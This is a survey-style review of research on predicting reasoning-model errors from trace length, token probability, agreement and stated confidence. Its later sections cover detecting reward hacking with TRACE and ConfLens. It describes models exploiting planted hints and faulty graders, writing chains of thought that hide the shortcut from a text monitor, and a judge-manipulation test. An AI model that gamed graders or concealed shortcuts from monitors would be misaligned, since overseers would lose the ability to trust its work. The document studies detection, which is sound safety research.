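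In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) measured how well the length of the chain of thought (the "trace") alone predicts errors. They tested six open-weight reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of ten sets, from trivia to medical exams. For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, to 0.81 on TriviaQA.

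Across the models, length predicted wrong answers about as well as the model's stated confidence did, with average AUROCs within two or three points of each other. When Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale and added them, the sum predicted better than either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

They attribute much of the effect to words at which the text could easily have continued differently, such as "maybe" and "wait". The number of these words rises with length, and the rank correlation is typically above 0.8. Counting a single word, most often "maybe", gave an average AUROC of 0.72, although they chose the best word for each set of questions after seeing the results.

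### Right and wrong answers to the same question

A long chain of thought might only mean that the question is hard, just as a high token count often means that a coding agent's task is hard. Devic and colleagues tested this on 10,000 maths questions that another language model had sorted by difficulty. Within each difficulty level, length still predicted errors better than chance. But the ratings are rough, and questions at the same level can differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular model.

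*ShorterBetter* (2025) makes a stricter comparison, between the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same problem. Two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, answered 150 maths problems ten times each. On the problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, its wrong answers were longer, by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger one. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain these gaps.

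Bai and colleagues found a slight tendency in the other direction among coding agents, where the cheapest of four runs on a task was somewhat more likely to fail than the next cheapest. Both results are plausible, because a coding agent can stop before it has read the right file or run the tests, while a model answering a maths problem has no such steps to skip.

Average lengths can exaggerate the difference between typical right and wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose wrong answers on TriviaQA averaged 2,846 characters and whose right answers averaged 795. The medians were much closer, at 836 and 631, so a small number of extremely long responses produced most of the gap between the averages. The same could be true of the gaps in *ShorterBetter*, which are also differences between averages.

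### Whether training causes the link

Devic and colleagues found that length was a much weaker signal in the same models before reasoning training. They conclude that this training, which teaches a model to write a long chain of thought before answering, changes how length relates to correctness.

One possible cause of long wrong answers is the way GRPO, a common training method, adjusts for length. GRPO rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, but its original version divides the reward or penalty by the length of the answer. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0002 per token for one of 5,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, so wrong answers may grow longer.

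To test this, Devic and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and with a corrected version that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with the corrected version. The division therefore can't be the whole cause. But both increases are small, so this experiment explains little of the much stronger signal in the larger models.

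The larger models also don't provide independent confirmation, because all six reasoning models in the main comparison started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and learned, directly or through another model, from text that DeepSeek-R1 had written. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on questions that were hard for it, all six could have learned to do the same by imitation.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a different design to challenge the role of training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch that turns the separate chain of thought on or off, so the same weights can answer with or without it. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, two Olmo-3 reasoning models, and two Gemma-3 models classed as having no reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, eight models answered 1,171 questions eight times each, giving 74,944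 answers.

The questions came from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain maths problems with free-form answers, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice. The table shows the AUROC of length. The last column is calculated from Althoubi's figures for MATH-500 and for the drop on the other four benchmarks.

| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
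| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | on | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | on | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Gemma-3-12B | none | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Gemma-3-27B | none | 0.929 | 0.709 |

On MATH-500, length predicts errors about equally well with and without reasoning, and it predicts them best for a Gemma model. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link, and counts this as a failed prediction. But switching reasoning off doesn't stop a model from working through a problem. Qwen3-8B still wrote about 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem with reasoning off, compared with 5,251 with it on.

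Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the type of question. Devic and colleagues mostly used knowledge questions, many of them multiple-choice, whose answers vary little in length. Maths problems need anything from a few lines to several pages of working. In Althoubi's data, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on free-answer maths and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice.

So a strong length signal doesn't require reasoning training, at least in maths. This doesn't fully answer Devic and colleagues, who kept the type of question constant by comparing models before and after training on the same questions. On the other four benchmarks in the table, every model with reasoning on also scores slightly higher than every model without it. Most likely, length predicts errors when a model has room to write more on hard questions. Any model has that room in maths, but it may need reasoning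 training to use it on knowledge questions.

Althoubi calls length the least portable of the signals tested. Its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 from MATH-500 to the other benchmarks. Much of that fall probably comes from the change of format, since 74% of the questions in the other benchmarks are multiple-choice, and length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on AMC, another set of maths problems. An operator would still face such a fall whenever an agent's questions changed.

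Words of doubt seem to add little to what length already shows about whether an answer is wrong. Counting expressions such as "maybe" and "perhaps" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the part that length explains. A possible exception appears in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), where wrong answers to a set of abstract puzzles contained about 0.4 more hedging expressions per thousand characters than right ones, after allowing for length. On a second set of tasks, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

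### How much the lengths overlap

Part of the link between length and error is trivial, because Althoubi stopped each response at 32,768 tokens and counted it as wrong if it had not reached an answer. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, 28% of the failures on AIME contained no answer. Such cases are easy to detect without measuring length.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of Gemma and Qwen, along with Mistral's Magistral, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They excluded cut-off and unreadable responses, which makes their estimate more useful. Length predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.686. The median wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark.

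Even so, Braun and colleagues consider length insufficient for judging a single answer, because they found so much overlap between the lengths of right and wrong answers. Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong and that the logarithms of the lengths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.686. About 43% of the longest tenth of answers would then be wrong, compared with about 6% of the shortest tenth. A reviewer who read only the longest tenth would find about a fifth of all the errors.

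On some tasks, longer reasoning goes with slightly better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested models on identifying causal relationships from documents. Most models scored slightly higher when their reasoning was longer, though the correlations were weak, below 0.2. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of its answers with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. Longer reasoning may help on this task because there are many separate relationships to find.

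As its title indicates, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* contrasts people, who tend to give up on difficult questions, with reasoning models, which keep going. In human tests, a very short response time can show that someone has stopped trying. A model that keeps writing when a question is too hard produces a long response instead, so a rule that looks for rapid guesses would miss it.

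### Four ways to measure confidence

Token probability comes directly from the model's output. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Every further token lowers the product, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here corresponds to a probability of 0.71 per token. Wording still affects the result, because the model divides probability between different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Lyon" and "It was Lyon".

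Agreement between samples avoids this problem by comparing the answers themselves, but it counts only the most common one. Semantic entropy also takes account of how the remaining answers are distributed. A second model first groups answers with the same meaning, however they are worded. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

which is 0.90 for ten samples that say Lyon six times, Paris three times and Nice once. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same and 2.30 if all ten differed. The version that Braun and colleagues use also gives more weight to answers with a higher token probability.

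P(True) is a variant of stated confidence in which the model is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false. The measure of confidence is the probability the model gives to "true".

The table shows how well some of these signals predicted errors in Braun and colleagues' experiments. For the last column, they sorted the answers into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The figures in that column are averages over the three models.

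| Signal | Answers needed | AUROC | AUROC among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| P(True) | 1, plus a second question | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| U-Lens | 1, plus access to the model's internal state | 0.711 | 0.692 |

In the last column, length predicts wrong answers almost no better than chance because the answers in each group are about equally long. Token probability and semantic entropy lose little of their predictive power, so they carry information that length doesn't. Semantic entropy requires ten answers but is barely better than average token probability, which requires one.

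U-Lens, Braun and colleagues' own method, measures how closely the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning resembles expressions of doubt, and multiplies this by the average uncertainty of its tokens. It scores highest, but only slightly above plain length, and customers of a hosted model can't use it because they can't see the model's internal state. *SELFDOUBT* points out that providers of closed reasoning models don't release token probabilities for the chain of thought either. It also describes both length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models.

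Agreement did better in Althoubi's experiments, with AUROCs of 0.845 to 0.898 across the five benchmarks combined. The two studies used different models and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Lucky guesses limit how well any of these signals can identify wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond right, where random guessing among four options would get 25%. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew 18% of the answers, and just over half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A lucky guess produces the same confidence as an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates that even a signal that perfectly separated known answers from guesses could reach an AUROC of only 0.735, so agreement's 0.605 is less poor than it looks.

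### Stated confidence and calibration

Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone doesn't help find errors. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Devic and colleagues found a real case of this trade-off. They asked Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model, for its confidence in its answers to medical questions, once as a phrase such as "highly likely" and once as a number from 0 to 100. With phrases, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of only 3 percentage points, but the AUROC was 0.627. With numbers, the average difference was 21 points and the AUROC was 0.709. The phrases were well calibrated mainly because most of them matched the model's overall accuracy.

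Models' confidence scores are also coarse. Across all ten sets of questions, Skywork-OR1 output only multiples of five, usually above 60 and most often 85 or 95. A cut-off of 90 would therefore depend mostly on how often the model output 95.

Calibration can also fail when a rule is used on a different model. Althoubi trained a formula on Gemma-3 to estimate the probability that an answer was right, then applied it to Olmo-3. It still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.837, but its estimates were off by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a formula trained on Olmo-3. An operator who changes models can therefore still use the formula to rank answers but needs a new cut-off.

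### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement and semantic entropy rely on wrong answers varying between samples. If a model has learned something false, or makes the same mistake every time, all the samples may give the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues, whose results Althoubi summarises, call these self-consistent errors. With fifteen samples per question, they found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied but only 0.46 for self-consistent ones. A value slightly below chance makes sense because identical samples have the lowest possible entropy, 0, while right answers sometimes vary.

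Althoubi's main finding is that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. The study measures this by the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the probability is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

If five of eight answers are wrong, and of those five, three are 12 and two are 15, then C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.4.

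Turning on reasoning raised C for both Qwen3 models on all five benchmarks, typically by 0.13. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Many of the ten increases are uncertain on their own, but their consistency is good evidence of a real effect. Because reasoning makes errors rarer, the problems that still produced errors could have been unusual, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which each mode gave at least two wrong answers. C was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

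A likely explanation is that a chain of thought removes careless mistakes, which vary, and leaves errors caused by a persistent misunderstanding. Althoubi doesn't test this directly.

Reasoning also made errors much less common. The share of problems on which at most three of the eight answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Agreement between answers became a slightly worse signal. Its AUROC for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 was 0.918 with reasoning on and 0.952 with it off, and on the other benchmarks it was 0.805 and 0.869. Matching answers from a reasoning model are still good evidence that it is right, but the remaining errors are harder to find by asking again.

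Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more confident answers more weight in a vote, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than choosing the most common answer. Weighting changed the outcome in 1.5% of cases, and the weighted choice was right in 56.3% of those. Althoubi tested confidence only as a way to choose between answers, so the results don't rule out using it to decide which answers a person should check.

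### Answer probability after a chain of thought

The probability a model assigns to its answer is harder to interpret after a long chain of thought. If the chain ends with "so the result is 42", the model will almost certainly answer 42, whether or not the calculation was right. The probability then measures how strongly the chain implies 42.

For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on even reversed what this probability indicated about correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals at once. In it, a higher answer probability counted in favour of an answer with reasoning off (weight +0.129) but against it with reasoning on (weight −0.176).

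The formula also includes agreement and length, which overlap with answer probability, so the negative weight applies only when those signals are held constant. It doesn't mean that confident answers were wrong more often overall. Each weight comes from a single fit without a margin of error, and Qwen3-32B showed no reversal, with weights of −0.379 and −0.080. It is safest for operators to test the direction of the answer probability signal for each model and mode.

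Averaging token probabilities over the whole chain of thought avoids relying on the final token, but it lets irrelevant text change the confidence score. Braun and colleagues fixed the answers to 24 simple questions, such as the colour of snow, and inserted counting sequences of up to 20,000 tokens into Gemma 4's reasoning. Measures that average over tokens made the model look more confident, because each next number was easy to predict, while measures that add up uncertainty made it look less confident.

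A single average also doesn't show where the uncertainty occurs, so *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks it through the chain of thought. The uncertainty curves for right and wrong answers overlap and both tend to fall, but they differ in some parts. In its tests on two sets of maths and logic questions, features such as the slope of the curve predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

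### From one answer to a whole run

None of these experiments involved tools, and confidence is harder to measure in an agent run, partly because small chances of error accumulate over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 67%. An agent that is well calibrated at every step would still be far too confident if it stated 98% for the whole run.

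An average confidence score can hide a single bad step. Suppose an agent writes 3,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.100, then adds an invented figure that is five tokens long, each with a probability of 0.3. The average falls only to about −0.102. Looking for the least probable step instead would make the invented figure easier to spot, but it would also flag many places where the agent just had several good ways to phrase a sentence.

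Agreement between repeated runs could work better for some fabricated results. If an agent looks up today's temperature, repeated runs should return nearly the same value, while invented temperatures will probably differ. This check would fail if the model kept inventing the same value, such as the 72 degrees that agentguard treats as suspicious. It would also fail for claims like "all tests pass", which an agent can repeat word for word without running a test. Many runs also can't be repeated safely, since ten attempts to place an order could produce ten orders.

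Adding step or token counts to a confidence signal may help, depending on how good that signal already is. In Devic and colleagues' experiments on single answers, length improved on stated confidence. But Althoubi's formula, which combined agreement with length and four other signals, was no better than agreement alone on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, with an average change in AUROC of −0.0003. These results don't show whether adding the counts would help for whole runs, where the number of steps also depends on the task, the harness and how much work the agent skipped.

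### Short, confident answers

Short, confident answers are less likely to contain ordinary errors. In the earlier example with a 20% error rate, only about 6% of the shortest answers were wrong, before taking confidence into account. Reviewing short, confident answers first would be a poor use of a reviewer's time.

The mechanism that makes wrong answers long may not apply to fabrication. A model that invents a bank balance doesn't have to search for it, so its chain of thought need not be longer, and a plausible balance can have a high token probability. The studies of single answers don't measure this, since their models had no tool results to invent and were wrong mostly because the questions were hard.

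Shortcuts that graders accept can also make short answers look more trustworthy, as they can for short agent runs.

Braun and colleagues also ran a small test on reward hacking, using 100 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response honestly attempted a task and the other exploited the way the task was scored, for instance by telling the judge to give a high mark. Token count distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.61, depending on the model. A measure of the model's internal state, built from similar pairs, reached 0.91 to 0.97 on kinds of cheating that weren't used to build it.

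The models in this test only read the responses and did not choose to cheat, so the measure can't detect an intention to cheat. Braun and colleagues think it mainly detects text that seems absurd or insincere. It did worst on cheats that read like ordinary writing, including plausible citations to sources that don't exist.

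## Measuring how early an answer is settled

A model can take a shortcut and still write a long, plausible chain of thought. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle about a horse that earns carrots by jumping around a chessboard and pays some of them in rent. The correct answer, 0, was placed before the question, where it looked like a problem number. The model calculated that the horse would earn 128 carrots and pay 126, leaving 2, but then answered 0 on the grounds that the horse would always pay more than it earned. Its reasoning never mentioned the number before the question.

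Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The usual safeguard is a monitor, a second language model that reads the chain of thought and looks for signs of cheating. A monitor works well when the model writes about its shortcut, but an unfaithful chain of thought may not mention it.

Length doesn't reveal the shortcut either. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained one model on problems with a loophole, which it learned to exploit, and another on the same problems without the loophole. Chain-of-thought length changed in much the same way in both. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the numbers of characters, words and sentences in cheating and honest answers and also found no clear difference.

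Another approach is to interrupt the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer. A model that copied its answer from the prompt can give it immediately, while a model that has to work it out usually can't.

### How TRACE scores an answer

Wang, Joshi and colleagues call their method TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. The name doesn't refer to the log of an agent run. The researchers take the chain of thought behind a finished answer, keep only the first part, say 25%, and add markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so the model has to answer at once. In maths, they sample five forced answers and average the reward, which is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In code, they take one answer and usually count the share of tests it passes. They repeat this at several cut-off points, plot the average reward against the share of the chain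 kept, and measure the area under the curve.

The table shows invented rewards for two answers that both end up correct.

| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, worked out | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Average reward, copied | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With cut-off points a quarter of the chain apart, the area is

score = 0.25 × (half the first value + the three middle values + half the last value)

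For the first answer, this gives 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.30. For the second, it gives 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.5) = 0.925. The two chains could still be equally long and convincing. This area describes a single answer and is different from AUROC.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues set the threshold for flagging an answer at the same model's average score before the training in which it could learn the shortcut. If that average were 0.40, they would flag the second answer but not the first.

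TRACE uses the same reward as the training, including any flaw in it. In one experiment, the grader accepted every negative number. A model that had learned this gave negative numbers at every cut-off point and earned the full reward each time, even if the numbers differed. TRACE therefore measures how early the model can earn the reward, which isn't always the same as how early it settles on its final answer.

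### Planted loopholes

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted four loopholes and trained models on each until the models earned more reward than a model trained without that loophole. Most of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer appears as the problem number | Any negative number passes |
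| Code | The prompt contains a solution, with a request not to use it and to admit it if used | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

The researchers labeled the answers by changing the loophole and checking whether the model still succeeded. For a loophole in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted the original answer as cheating if the model then failed. For a loophole in the grader, they regraded the answer with a correct grader. These labels are more trustworthy than a reader's opinion of the reasoning because they come from testing what the answer depended on.

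They compared TRACE with monitors that had 72 billion parameters for maths and 32 billion for code. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Across models and loopholes, TRACE's reported gains over these monitors are more than 65% in maths and more than 30% in code. In a test on one 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints in its prompts, TRACE's F1 was close to 1.0 in maths, while the monitor's levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

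The maths result is impressive, but the code result is harder to judge. If half of the answers were cheating, a detector that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A detector that hardly distinguishes cheating from honest answers can therefore have an F1 of 0.6. The code result does show that the monitor missed nearly all the cheating, since a detector that flags very little has an F1 near zero.

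TRACE also worked when only some of the training problems had a loophole. Its F1 rose above 0.8 after the model began to cheat, both when about a quarter of the maths problems contained hints and when half of them had a faulty grader.

Monitors catch shortcuts more often when the shortcuts take some work. Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised the hint "12" as "3 × 3 + 3" and made other hints that needed more steps. The models took longer to learn to use these hints and had to write out the calculation, so the monitor caught them, but it often missed the plain hints. Measuring how early an answer is settled therefore seems to complement monitoring, and to be most useful for shortcuts that need no visible work.

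Wang, Pham and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original study, retested TRACE and got weaker results. Its F1 was about 0.6 in code and on multiple-choice logic questions, where the shortcut was to guess among the options. In maths, it reached at most 0.53 early in training, before cheating was common. Their own method compares how each answer would change the model's weights if the model trained on it. It scored about 0.8 in code and logic, but requires a reviewer to label a few examples.

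Another experiment tested whether TRACE could help repair a model that had begun to cheat. The model was then trained further on newly sampled answers of its own that TRACE rated as honest. In maths, it then gave correct answers that didn't depend on the hint on 35.0% of test problems, compared with 32.0% after training on a random selection of its correct answers. This gain didn't carry over to code, where the figure was 15.4% with TRACE and 15.9% with random selection.

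Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest that TRACE could also find unknown loopholes. They divided answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers. The same exercise failed when a monitor sorted the answers, so the TRACE groups were cleaner. But the researchers' instructions had told the model that cheating cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the test doesn't show that the method can find an unfamiliar loophole.

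### Replacing the reward

TRACE needs a grader at every cut-off point. A grader is already available during training, but many deployed models answer questions that no program can grade. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compare the forced answers with the model's own final answer. They interrupt the model every 30 tokens, sample five answers, and record the first point at which at least four match the final one.

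In one test of this measure, a 3-billion-parameter model attempted 50 school maths problems twice, once with the correct answer as a hint and once without. The typical answer settled after 73% of the chain of thought without the hint and after 3% with it. The settling point distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878, or 0.931 for the 40 problems that the model solved both times.

However, the hint stayed in the prompt during the interruptions, so even a model that was solving the problem properly might copy it when forced to answer early. The model also solved 40 of the 50 problems without the hint, so it may not have relied on the hint when it had one. The experiment shows that the answer was available early, but not that the model needed the hint. Wang, Joshi and colleagues' study gives better evidence that the test detects use of the hint, because the cheating and honest models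 both saw prompts with the hint and only the cheating model could earn the reward early.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, go a step further and use no sampled answers at all. Their framework, ConfLens, measures the model's confidence after each step of its reasoning and takes the area under the resulting curve. The framework can use various measures of confidence. Their own is the Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS), which they calculate from the probabilities of the first token after the marker that begins the answer. If pᵢ is the probability of token i, then

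DACS = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

DACS is the entropy with its sign reversed, so a higher value means more confidence. If an interrupted model gives a probability of 0.90 to the digit 4 and 0.05 each to 1 and 7, the score is −0.39. If all ten digits were equally likely, it would be −2.30. Unlike semantic entropy, DACS uses only one token.

The score takes little computation because it uses only one token, but this also limits it. In a long answer, the first token may be only an opening bracket or the first digit of a number, and the model's confidence in that token can be high while the rest of the answer is still undecided. This could help explain the weaker results in code, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to longer answers.

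### ConfLens compared with TRACE

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of shortcut. With a stated hint, the prompt claims that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value. With a hidden hint, the answer appears as the question number in maths tasks, and without explanation at the start of the prompt in code tasks. With a biased grader, the model earns the reward for any number divisible by 5 in maths tasks, and for any answer containing a 2 in code tasks. In one example with the biased grader, the model correctly found that the answer was the sum of 1 and 15, then gave 15 instead of 16.

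The models were trained with hidden hints or a biased grader, but they received the stated hint only when answering, not during training. The table lists the AUROC of TRACE first, then that of ConfLens with DACS.

| Task and shortcut | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, stated hint | 0.702 / 0.784 | 0.768 / 0.800 | 0.808 / 0.827 |
| Maths, hidden hint | 0.923 / 0.874 | 0.882 / 0.858 | 0.952 / 0.944 |
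| Maths, biased grader | 0.941 / 0.928 | 0.866 / 0.904 | 0.933 / 0.952 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.601 / 0.637 | 0.684 / 0.710 | 0.627 / 0.684 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.708 / 0.774 | 0.678 / 0.726 | 0.649 / 0.688 |
| Code, biased grader | 0.759 / 0.773 | 0.680 / 0.702 | 0.714 / 0.730 |

ConfLens has the higher AUROC in 14 of the 18 comparisons, though the average advantage is only 0.02. In maths, TRACE is better for all three models with hidden hints and for Qwen2.5-3B with a biased grader. Both methods do much better in maths than in code, and in maths both do worse on stated hints than on the other two shortcuts.

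Small differences in the table may not mean much. The paper reports both 0.928 and 0.904 for ConfLens on Qwen2.5-3B with a biased grader in maths. Its three maths results for TRACE on that model are also identical to those for plain agreement between sampled answers. The two methods use different calculations, so one set of figures may be mislabelled.

The difference in running time is clearer. For Qwen2.5-3B in maths, ConfLens took 0.35 seconds per question and TRACE took 3.82 seconds, because TRACE sampled eight answers at each cut-off point. Zhang and colleagues report that TRACE took about 15 times as long on average. A GPT-4o monitor, which reads the text, took 0.18 seconds, but its F1 in maths was only about 0.6, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for ConfLens on the same Qwen model. On code with a stated hint, all three methods had an F1 of about 0.63, so ConfLens and TRACE, which force early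 answers, did almost no better than the monitor.

### Asking the model for its confidence

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of asking Qwen2.5-3B how confident it was, and both worked badly. In one, the model chose between two letters to say whether it thought its reasoning would lead to a passing answer. In the other, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Task and shortcut | Pass or fail | Stated number | DACS |
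|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, stated hint | 0.283 | 0.763 | 0.784 |
| Maths, hidden hint | 0.437 | 0.406 | 0.874 |
| Maths, biased grader | 0.467 | 0.475 | 0.904 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.135 | 0.330 | 0.637 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.261 | 0.588 | 0.774 |
| Code, biased grader | 0.572 | 0.540 | 0.773 |

These are AUROCs, so a value below 0.5 means the model was less confident when it took a shortcut. A value of 0.135 is still informative, because treating low confidence as suspicious instead would give 0.865, well above the 0.637 for DACS. But the direction changes from one setting to another, so an operator who doesn't know which shortcut a model is using wouldn't know whether to treat high or low confidence as suspicious.

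Zhang and colleagues think the models understate their confidence when they take shortcuts, and compare this to a model hiding its abilities. A simpler explanation is that the low ratings were accurate. The model was instructed to judge whether the partial reasoning was sound. In the tests with hints, a case counted as a shortcut only if the model got the question wrong without the hint, so its reasoning in those cases probably contained more mistakes.

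Measuring confidence as the probability of the correct answer can fail when a shortcut leads to wrong answers. This measure gave the highest AUROC in the study for hidden hints in maths on this model, 0.947, because the hint was the correct answer. With the biased grader, the AUROC fell to 0.100, because the model had learned to give wrong answers that the grader accepted. DACS avoids this problem by measuring only how certain the model is, whatever the answer.

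### Honest answers that settle early

A model that knows the capital of France can name it before writing any reasoning. Its answer settles as early as a copied answer, so neither TRACE nor ConfLens can distinguish the two from the curve alone.

This happens often, even in large models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). Besides forcing early answers, they trained probes, small programs that predict the model's final answer from its internal state. For 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 answers to general exam questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

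On difficult science questions, however, forced answers started near the level of guessing and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Difficulty therefore affects when an answer settles, even when nobody has planted a shortcut. Model size matters too. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could predict larger models' answers earlier on the same questions, so a threshold that works for a small model could raise many false alarms on a larger one.

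Settling early didn't usually make the answers worse. Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%. On the exam questions, this kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and saved 68% of its tokens.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's forced answer stays the same from before the first sentence of reasoning to the end. They tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning, without planting any shortcuts. The middle column of the table gives the range of their results.

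The last column is a calculation of what these results would mean for an alarm that flags every answer that never changes. It assumes that one answer in ten is a shortcut, that 90% of shortcuts are settled from the start, and that honest answers behave as in the middle column.

| Task | Answers that never changed | Share of alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric maths answers | 8–31% | 24–56% |
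| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 13–17% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 10–16% |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 9–10% |

For tool choices, the alarm would be about as useful as picking answers at random. It does best in maths, where both Wang, Joshi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also got their strongest results. An alarm that used the whole curve would perform somewhat differently, but it couldn't tell honest answers from copied ones if both had flat curves.

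Studies of how early models settle on an answer can seem to contradict each other because their tasks differ. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that removing the chain of thought changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, which adds to the evidence for early settling. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, fewer than 5% of the answers that ended up correct were already correct after the first step. The first study included questions that models could answer without reasoning, such as whether a statement contains an anachronism, while in the second the models built up their answers step by step.

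A model can also settle on an answer early because of an ordinary mistake. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about images, with no planted hints. In 33.8% of its errors, the model had misjudged the question and settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning.

Whether a memorised answer counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Remembering a fact is a legitimate way to answer a trivia question, but remembering the published fix for a software bug defeats the purpose of a test of bug repair. Measuring how early the answer is settled doesn't show whether the model remembered the fix, copied it from its prompt, or worked it out quickly because the repair was easy.

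Comparing when an answer settles with and without a suspicious line in the prompt is more informative than applying a fixed threshold. If the answer to the same question settles at the start with the line and only near the end without it, the line probably supplied the answer. But someone who already suspects a line can change it and see whether the answer changes, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues did to create their labels, so measuring how early an answer settles is most useful when nobody knows where the loophole is.

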